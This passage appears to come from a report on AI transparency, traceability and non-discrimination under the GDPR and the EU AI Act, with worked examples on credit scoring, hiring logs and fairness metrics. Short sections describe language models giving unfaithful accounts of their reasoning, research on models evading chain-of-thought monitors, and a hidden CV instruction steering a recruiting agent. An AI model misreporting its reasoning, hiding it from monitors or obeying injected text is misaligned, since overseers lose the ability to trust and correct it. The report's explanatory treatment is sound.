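A model's explanation of an output can also be plausible without describing how the model produced it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but differs from the process the researchers found.

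### What a company owes a refused customer

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed explanations of automated decisions in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rates people's creditworthiness. The refusal was puzzling because, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good.

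The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it, or had at least failed to adequately explain why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough. A full description of every step is also insufficient, according to the lawyer's headnotes in Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed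 the result. If the company pleads trade secrecy, it must show the information to an authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

The words "actually applied" matter most because they rule out a general leaflet about how credit scoring works. But the ruling leaves many questions open, including how many factors a company must mention, and it doesn't require the comparison with different data in every case.

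The duty fell on the rating company as well as the phone operator because the CJEU had held in the SCHUFA case of 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, the rating company could have argued that it only supplied a number.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, who must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of the system's output. It applies only to significant decisions that the people affected consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

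Article 86 is not among the provisions that legislators postponed in 2026, so it has formally applied since August. Probably few people can use it yet, because it depends on a system being classified as high-risk under Annex III, and that classification applies only from December 2027. The exemption for older systems in Article 111 also covers deployers, as the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke shows. On a literal reading, a private company could use an unchanged system from 2026 to refuse a customer in 2029 and owe no explanation under Article 86. The customer would then have to rely on the GDPR.

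### Two true explanations of one refusal

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the data that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this approach for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). These explanations appeal to companies because they don't require describing the whole system, and to customers because they are short.

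Suppose the scoring software starts everyone at 500 points. It adds 5 points for every €100 of monthly income and 10 for each year at the current address, and subtracts 40 for each missed payment in the past two years. The phone company accepts customers with at least 600 points.

| Factor | Applicant's data | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | – | 500 |
| Monthly income | €2,000 | +100 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −80 |
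| Years at address | 3 | +30 |
| **Total** | | **550** |

The company could tell the applicant that it would have accepted her if she earned €3,000 a month, which would have brought her to exactly 600. It could also say that it would have accepted her without the two missed payments, which would have brought her to 630. Both explanations are true. If the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, the explanation about payments lets her spot the mistake and win her case, whereas the one about income leaves her thinking that she is too poor for a €10 contract.

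Ranking the factors by importance doesn't solve this, because the ranking depends on whom the company compares the applicant with. Suppose the average accepted customer earns €2,600, has missed no payments and has spent four years at the same address, for a score of 670. The applicant scores 120 points lower, and missed payments account for 80 of those points. Accepted customers in her own city earn €3,200 on average, have missed one payment and have spent two years at the same address, for a score of 640. Compared with them, she loses 60 points on income and 40 on missed payments, so income becomes the main reason for her lower score.

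A counterfactual also does not guarantee a different decision. If the applicant moves to another city for a job that pays €3,000, she no longer has three years at the same address. Her new score is 570, and the company refuses her again.

Part of this is easy to test. An auditor can take 1,000 refusals, change the data as each explanation describes, run the system again and count how often the result changes. For software this simple, the figure should be 100%. But the explanation about income would pass every time, so the test can't show whether the company chose a useful explanation. A better letter would list the data used, with its values, before offering any counterfactuals. That is easy with three factors, but with 200 the company has to select some, and it has an incentive to leave out those that invite a dispute.

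### Explanations that don't match the system

The scoring software above is simple enough for anyone to check an explanation by hand. For complex models, companies often use separate tools that vary the inputs and estimate which ones mattered. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can deceive two popular tools of this kind. They built models that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs the tools generated, so the explanations pointed to harmless factors. This required deliberate deception, so it is weak evidence about honest companies, but an auditor can't assume every company is honest.

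Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers another kind of explanation. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

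Both models are now old, and the test may be harsher than it looks, because following a hint takes so little thought that a model has no need to write it down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task was too hard to complete without written steps. Written reasoning can therefore help catch a model carrying out a complicated plan, even if it is a poor guide to simple decisions. It may be getting less useful, though. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

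A credit refusal is closer to the simple case. A model could easily be influenced by an applicant's postcode and still write two sensible paragraphs about income. The CJEU requires the phone company to describe the procedure it actually applied, and a letter that copied those paragraphs might not do that. The company can test for this with Chen and colleagues' method, by changing only the postcode in a few hundred applications. Whenever the decision changes, the reasoning should mention the postcode. If it often doesn't, the company shouldn't use that reasoning as its explanation.

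### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of disclosure covers companies rather than individual decisions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

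Indicators are more specific than "transparency about data". To meet one, a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data. To meet another, it discloses whether it has measured the overlap between its training data and its test questions. Overlap can inflate a model's score because the model has already seen some of the questions. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap.

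| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Main basis for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies' own reports; information gathered by researchers for six |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranked IBM first with 95 points and xAI and Midjourney joint last with 14. Companies were least open about training data, training computation, and how their models were used and what impact they had after release. Publishing a model's parameters did not guarantee a good score, since DeepSeek and Alibaba did so and scored 32 and 26.

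The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates the decline. In 2025 the researchers replaced the indicators, made several of them stricter, and scored a different group of companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions readers about the change in indicators. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, which no change of criteria can explain. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

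The Index is a good measure of how much companies publish, but it has the usual weaknesses of a total score. Publishing an organisation chart counts as much as publishing an evaluation of the model's risks. A company also rightly gets points for disclosing something unflattering, so a high score doesn't mean that its model is safe. Scores also reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

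The AI Act may not raise these scores much. Article 53 requires providers to give most of the documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model, and to publish only the summary of training content. The models scored in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which include OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, also came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

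### Do people read notices, and does it matter?

Supporters of disclosure often claim that it creates trust and accountability, but it can do so only if someone reads what companies disclose, understands it and acts on it.

Hardly anyone reads long terms and conditions. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020) asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network. Its terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this.

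An Article 50 notice can be a single sentence, so these studies are weak evidence of whether people will read it. A better comparison is *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), in which Luo, Tong and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Some received a sales call from a person and others from a chatbot. The chatbot sold as well as experienced staff when it didn't identify itself, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot. These customers clearly noticed, understood and acted on the disclosure, but it made them trust the caller less.

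*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label made readers consider headlines less accurate, whether or not they were true. A company that wants trust therefore has a reason to hide its use of AI, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory. People who know they are talking to a machine can ask for a human or withhold their medical history, and they are entitled to that choice even if they use it unwisely.

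More information doesn't always help deployers either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much to look at. An assessor could therefore test a phone company's staff in the same way as recruiters, by planting wrong scores and counting how many they catch. That count matters more than whether the staff found the instructions clear.

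Disclosure can still work if most people ignore it, because one expert or journalist who reads a document can tell millions of others about it. The campaigners who brought down SyRI were also a tiny minority of the people it affected. Relying on a few careful shoppers to keep sellers honest for everyone is less promising. Bakos and colleagues tested that idea for software licences and found too few readers for it to be plausible.

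The Index provides some evidence for this defence. Few customers of an AI company will look up its score, but the companies paid attention to the first edition. In 2024 they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, according to Wan and colleagues. The drop in participation a year later suggests this kind of pressure works only while companies care about their scores.

The defence also supports some kinds of disclosure much better than others. A journalist can't do much with a notice telling customers they are talking to a chatbot, but could do a lot with error rates for different groups of customers. Under the AI Act, the notice goes to the public, while the error rates go to deployers and into a confidential file. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents from that file through the market surveillance authority, but the Act gives journalists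 and independent researchers no such right. If legislators want experts to hold companies to account, publishing the accuracy figures from the instructions for use would be a better start than adding more notices.

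## Traceability

An AI system is traceable if someone can later reconstruct what it did in a particular case, which software version did it, what data that version used and on whose instruction it acted. Accuracy figures, which describe average performance, don't show why a system marked one emergency call as routine or ranked one job applicant 74th.

A system can be fully traceable without being transparent. The agencies behind SyRI could have logged every step of every search, and the residents would have known nothing about it. Publishing all of a model's parameters also doesn't make its use traceable. If a company runs the model without keeping logs, it won't be able to find out later what output a customer received.

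International bodies have disagreed about where traceability belongs. The Ethics Guidelines treat it as part of transparency. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) reports that the OECD originally put it under robustness, security and safety, then moved it to accountability in May 2024, along with risk management. In the OECD text, the purpose of traceability is to let people analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. Accountability seems the best place for it, because a log that is good enough for fixing software may leave out who gave the instruction, which is often the most important fact in an inquiry.

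### What the AI Act requires providers to keep

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this duty, like the others for high-risk systems, applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

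For most systems, the article doesn't list what a log must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. According to the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, its logs must include at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
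- the people who verified the result.

Even this list covers input data only when the system finds a match, so an inspector can examine false matches but not cases where it missed a wanted person. The list also omits the model version and the threshold for declaring a match. Bisconti and Galisai argue that such logs should record the threshold, because the same two photographs can match at one threshold and not at another.

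Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26, in its 2024 wording, sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for a hiring system, because an applicant who learns after nine months that an employer rejected nearly everyone over 50 may find the logs no longer exist.

The provider keeps the technical file for ten years. The file describes how the provider designed and tested the system, but not what the system did on a given day. An authority investigating a three-year-old decision may therefore have no record of it, even with a complete description of the software.

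The EU database is the only one of these records that is mostly public. In the 2024 wording of the Act, providers of high-risk systems from Annex III register their own name, the system's intended purpose and its status, such as whether they have withdrawn it. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The database can help someone find which company to ask about a system, but it contains no logs.

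### Two draft standards for logs

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. The European one is prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026. Its planned publication date is 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the engineering of logs more generally. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard provides the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the Act. In June 2026 neither standard was finished, though the international one had reached its final draft.

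The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A rejected job applicant needs more than this. A log could show that the right version of the software was ranking applications for the right kind of job, but not why it ranked hers so low.

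However, the draft usefully counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so the log of an emergency-call system could record that a dispatcher did not recheck a call. It also usefully requires the provider to set the level of traceability according to the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must last long enough for someone to identify and attribute it, which could be much longer than six months.

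In ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November 2025 draft of the international standard, a log entry can contain a timestamp, the component or person that generated the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The draft doesn't list the model version separately. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists component identifiers among the information to log, and a careful provider would include the model version in them. Bisconti and Galisai explicitly list the model version, along with the data sources a system consulted and any outside tools it called.

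The ISO/IEC draft also concedes that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use. By then, they can't go back and log the events they missed. Logging everything would avoid this problem, but it costs money, slows the system down and conflicts with data protection.

### Reconstructing one rejected application

In a hypothetical case, the software that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs placed one applicant 74th out of 200. The recruiter read only the top 60, and she received a rejection two days later. An investigator would need roughly the following fields, shown with invented entries.

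| Field | Entry | What the investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time and case number | 3 March, 14:02, application 117 | Which event the other fields belong to |
| Input as the system received it | Text of her CV, with one job missing | Whether the system read her application correctly |
| Comparison data | Job description and the other 199 applications | Why her score put her 74th |
| Model version | 4.2 | Which model produced the score |
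| Settings | Random seed; cut-off after rank 60 | Whether the employer changed anything |
| Output | Score 0.61, rank 74 | What the recruiter saw |
| Instruction | Recruiter 17 requested a ranking for this job | Who used the system, and for what |
| Human action | Nobody opened the application | Whether a person reviewed the result |

The comparison data is easy to forget, but it is needed to explain the applicant's rank, which depends on the other applicants. The input field is the most useful in this case because it shows that the software lost one of her previous jobs when it extracted the text from her CV.

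Now remove the model version. Suppose the provider was replacing version 4.1 with version 4.2 in the first two weeks of March, one employer at a time. The log still shows the missing job, the score and the recruiter's failure to open the application. But the investigator can no longer answer these questions:

- Had the provider assessed the version that ranked her?
- Do the test results in the technical file apply to it?
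- Did the update cause the missing job?
- Which other applicants did the same fault affect?

The version field matters most to other people. If the software ranked 40,000 applications in those two weeks, 15,000 of them with version 4.2, the provider could use the field to check only those 15,000 for the fault instead of all 40,000.

The provider might get around this by running both versions on the logged data to see which one produces a score of 0.61. This works only if the provider has kept both versions, the results are repeatable and the two scores differ. Bisconti and Galisai point out that many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, and that fixing the random seed often fails to reproduce the conditions of real use.

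To rerun the ranking, the investigator also needs the model itself, not just its version number. The records that Article 18 requires providers to keep for ten years are all documents, so a provider could keep every one of them and still delete version 4.2.

Traceability is fairly easy to test, although the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues includes only controls for record-keeping. An auditor could pick 100 past decisions at random, give an outsider only the logs and the archived software, and count how many decisions the outsider can reproduce and explain. The auditor should pick the cases, because a provider would naturally choose ones with complete logs. Even if the outsider succeeded on all 100, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, which is probably good enough for a hiring system.

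### When an updated system is no longer the one that was assessed

A log can record that version 4.2 ranked the applicant, but someone still has to decide whether the assessment of version 4.1 also covers version 4.2. Under the Act, that depends on whether the change was a *substantial modification*. A change to a system already on the market is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Recital 128, a system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment.

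The recital is broader than Article 3(23) because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, whereas the article requires that compliance "is affected". A provider that retrains a model without knowing what the retraining will do might need a new assessment under the recital's wording but not under the article's. Providers will probably prefer the article's wording, which is the binding text.

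*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* illustrates the problem with software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints to protect older patients and introduces counterfactual explanations. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians notice that the explanations have become useless. The provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

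Under the Act, the clinicians probably have the better case unless the provider planned these changes in advance. The Act also requires that deployers be able to interpret the output, so stable accuracy isn't enough. But it doesn't specify how much worse the explanations must get before they affect compliance, and the provider, who would pay for a new assessment, makes the first judgement.

The paper proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly and the same level of performance on them. Read literally, this would make almost every retrained model a new system, since its error rate will rarely be exactly the same. The paper therefore suggests grouping performance into a few broad levels. Fluctuations within a level wouldn't matter, but a drop to a lower level should prompt a reassessment.

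This is better than "affected" because an auditor can check it. But the level combines accuracy, safety, fairness and other properties, so a temporary decline in one can be acceptable if the others stay high. That may be reasonable if response time slows slightly, but it is much less reasonable if the software becomes more accurate overall while getting worse for older patients. Setting a separate minimum level for each property would avoid this problem.

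Whatever the criterion, the updated system has to be compared with the version the provider assessed, not the one before the latest update. Suppose the ranking software found 80% of suitable applicants when the provider assessed it, against a minimum of 70%, and each monthly update lowers this share by one percentage point. No single update looks substantial, but after eleven the share is 69%. The provider will notice only if it has kept the original result and repeats the same test.

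The same problem arises with copies. In the paper's example, the provider has sold the software to twelve healthcare institutions. If one discovers a dangerous fault, an authority has to decide whether the other eleven copies have it too, which is harder if each institution has its own settings or sells the software on under another name. The Act has no general rule for when two copies count as the same system. The paper proposes comparing their purpose, requirements and current performance. But a list of the version and settings each institution runs is more useful for tracing a fault, since two copies can perform equally well and fail for different reasons.

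### Agents that use other tools and models

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, often by calling other software. A recruiting agent might send each CV to a text extractor, look up former employers on the web, get a summary from another company's language model and then write to the applicants. An investigator tracing the results of the recruiter's single instruction has to reconstruct a chain of events at several companies.

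Each step needs an identifier that links it to the recruiter's original request. The ISO/IEC draft requires logs to connect related events when this is necessary for managing risk and technically feasible, and it lists handoffs between AI systems as a source of log data. Bisconti and Galisai also recommend logging each tool the agent used, the parameters it passed and the result. For a web search, that means saving the text the agent found, because the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

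Tasks with more steps are harder to trace fully, because any step may leave an incomplete record. If each step has a 99% chance of leaving a complete record, independently of the others, then 95% of five-step tasks are fully traceable, but only 82% of twenty-step tasks. Clocks that disagree by a few seconds can also make steps appear in the wrong order, so a cause may look like an effect.

It also gets harder to establish on whose instruction the agent acted. An applicant could hide a sentence in a CV that tells the agent to rank that CV first. If the log mixes the recruiter's instructions with text that the agent read, the investigator may conclude that the recruiter ordered the manipulation. The log should mark where each piece of text came from, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the log.

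The other company may change its language model while everything else stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. These models are old now, but many products still depend on models that another company updates. The definition of substantial modification doesn't specify who must make the change, so a supplier's update could count as one even if the provider of the recruiting agent never changed its own code. To avoid unnoticed changes, the provider needs either a supplier that lets it stay on a fixed version or a set of test cases that it reruns regularly.

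### Where the training data came from

If version 4.2 treats older applicants badly, the investigator will want to know what data the provider trained it on. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard form for recording this information. Whoever creates a dataset answers questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. In its 2024 wording, Annex IV of the AI Act requires datasheets in the technical file where relevant, including the origin of the data and how the provider selected and labelled it.

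Information about datasets is often missing or wrong by the time a provider needs it. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no licence information, and more than half of the listed licences were wrong. A provider that copied those details into its technical file could complete the form with false entries. Bisconti and Galisai note that many providers rely on data from third parties or on poorly documented open data. They argue for stricter evidence requirements where the system could do more harm, which is more realistic than demanding a perfect history of every file.

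Even a perfect datasheet, which links a model version to a dataset, usually can't link one decision to particular training examples. The investigator might learn that only 3% of the CVs in the training data came from people over 50. That is a plausible cause of the problem and a good reason for further tests, but it doesn't prove what caused the problem.

### Marks on AI-generated content

A log at the provider isn't much help to someone who comes across a generated image, recording or text online, outside the system that made it. Article 50(2) of the Act therefore requires providers to mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect. DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes this marking from disclosure, which is the visible notice to people.

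There are three main techniques:

- **Signed metadata.** The provider attaches a statement of the file's origin and signs it cryptographically, so that anyone can detect later tampering. The best-known standard is C2PA, whose records go by the name Content Credentials.
- **Watermarks.** The provider makes imperceptible changes to the content itself, such as slight shifts in pixels or a statistical pattern in the choice of words.
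- **Fingerprinting and logging.** The provider stores a compact description of each output, or the output itself, and compares suspicious content with its records.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to use them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duty is mandatory and has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market by then since 2 December 2026.

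According to Slaughter and May, the Code generally requires signatories to combine several techniques because none is currently sufficient alone. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, reports that signatories must use signed metadata and watermarks, while fingerprinting and logging are optional. They must also offer the public a free way to detect their marks. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work together, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each company's tool. The Act calls for marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC believes no existing technique meets all four criteria.

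Metadata is the easiest mark to lose. According to Mondaq's summary of a draft of the Code, it can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads a file. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. One video is a small sample, but the result is poor. The Code's signatories promise to preserve existing marks when content passes through their AI systems, but this doesn't stop a social network from removing metadata during an ordinary upload.

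Watermarks survive ordinary handling better, but a deliberate attack may still remove them. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise to watermarked images and then used a generative model to restore them. This removed 93–99% of the marks made with RivaGAN, a relatively robust method, whereas older attacks had removed at most 3%. Newer watermarks may be harder to remove, but attackers also have much better image models than in 2023.

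For text, logging looks more promising. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) used software to reword AI-generated passages, then searched for the originals in a database of 15 million outputs. The search found 80–97% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 100 students. Logging also requires the provider to keep what its users generate.

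These failure rates make a missing mark weak evidence that an image is not AI-generated. Suppose half of 1,000 online images are AI-generated and the marks survive on 60% of those. A detector with no false positives finds 300 AI-generated images. Of the remaining 700 images, 200 are also AI-generated, so someone who assumes that no unmarked image is AI-generated will be wrong 29% of the time. The share is higher if some images were never marked, as will happen when people run their own models and switch the marking off.

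Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that signatories must test their marking and detection before putting a system on the market. The most useful results would be the share of marks that survive compression, cropping, a screenshot and a regeneration attack, each measured separately, and the rate of false alarms on human work. A single detection rate on untouched files would look excellent but reveal little about how well detection works on the files people encounter.

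## Non-discrimination

An AI system is non-discriminatory if it doesn't put anyone at an unjustified disadvantage because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or age. A log that shows which version of a program rejected a job applicant and what data it used usually can't show whether the program discriminated against her, because that depends on how it treats other people. There are several reasonable ways to compare groups, and a system that passes one comparison often has to fail another.

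### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and statistical bias

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as software would if it deducted points from every woman's application. EU law does not require intent, although the nearest concept in American law, *disparate treatment*, usually does.

*Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Software that rejects anyone whose CV has a gap of more than a year will probably exclude more mothers than fathers. An EU employer can defend such a rule by showing that it passes a proportionality test, which limits on fundamental rights must also pass. The US counterpart is *disparate impact*, and US employers can argue that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business.

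*Statistical bias* is consistent error in one direction. A model that underestimates every applicant's performance by 10% is biased, but it disadvantages nobody if the employer uses only the ranking. Conversely, a model could correctly predict that wheelchair users will work more slowly in a building without lifts. The model has no statistical bias, but an employer who rejected them for that reason would probably break the law.

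Deleting sex or ethnic origin from the data prevents only the crudest form of direct discrimination, because a model can often infer them from a first name, a postcode or a university.

### Selection rates and error rates

Suppose a system selects job applicants and someone can later establish who was qualified. The system has selected some qualified people (true positives, TP) and rejected others (false negatives, FN). It has also selected some unqualified people (false positives, FP) and rejected others (true negatives, TN). The most common metrics compare these numbers between groups.

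| Metric | Formula for each group | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | How often the system selects members of the group |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group | How far the group lags behind |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | How many of those selected are qualified |
| Miss rate, or false negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | How many qualified people the system rejects |
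| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | How many unqualified people the system selects |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines three fairness criteria. Across groups, *statistical parity* requires equal selection rates, *predictive parity* requires equal precision, and *error rate balance* requires equal miss rates and equal false positive rates.

American regulators have traditionally looked at the impact ratio. Under their *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but not proof of discrimination. The ratio ignores sampling error. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but a difference of two people could easily be chance. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a ratio below 0.8 as adverse impact only if the difference is also statistically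 significant.

### Two groups with different base rates

In this invented example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants. The proportion of qualified people, or *base rate*, is 50% in A and 20% in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Selected | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
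| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Miss rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The employer can truthfully say that the system treats the groups equally, because selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, and qualified applicants are equally likely to be selected. A critic can reply, also truthfully, that the impact ratio is 0.4, half the minimum under the four-fifths rule, and that an unqualified member of A is four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified member of B.

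The conflict follows from the different base rates. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, miss rate *m* and precision *v*.

1. The group contains *pN* qualified people, and the system selects (1 − *m*)*pN* of them.
2. These make up a share *v* of everyone it selects, so it selects (1 − *m*)*pN*/*v* people in total.
3. The unqualified people among them number (1 − *m*)*pN* × (1 − *v*)/*v*.
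4. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

This equation, from Chouldechova, gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If the groups have equal precision and miss rates but different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the system selects no unqualified people or no qualified ones.

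Dividing the total from the second step by *N* gives a selection rate of *p*(1 − *m*)/*v*. When precision and miss rates are equal across groups, the impact ratio is therefore the ratio of the base rates, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so even a system that made no errors would fail the four-fifths rule here.

The employer can change which metric is unequal by selecting more people from B, but more of them would be unqualified. Raising the false positive rate in B to 20% would mean selecting 160 unqualified people from B instead of 40, and precision in B would fall to 50%. Reaching an impact ratio of 0.8 without rejecting more people from A would mean selecting 400 people from B, at least half of them unqualified.

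Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% are qualified. The average score of qualified people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people.

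If these two averages are *x* and *y*, calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. For group A this becomes 1 − *x* = *y*, and for group B 1 − *x* = 4*y*. Both equations hold only if *y* = 0 and *x* = 1, meaning that the system gives every qualified person 100% and everyone else 0%. In general, the three conditions are compatible only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the conditions requires coming close to one of those two cases. Replacing the software with a human recruiter wouldn't help, since the proof doesn't depend on who assigns the scores.

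The proofs assume that someone knows who is qualified. If assessors overlooked 200 good applicants in group B, the true base rate there would be 40%, and every figure for B except the selection rate would be wrong. An auditor should check how the employer measured qualification before accepting different base rates as an excuse for a low impact ratio.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about these metrics concerned COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the program was biased. Compared with white defendants, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high-risk among those who did not reoffend, and about half as likely to have been rated low-risk among those who did.

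Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend, so a judge had no reason to interpret the rating differently depending on a defendant's race.

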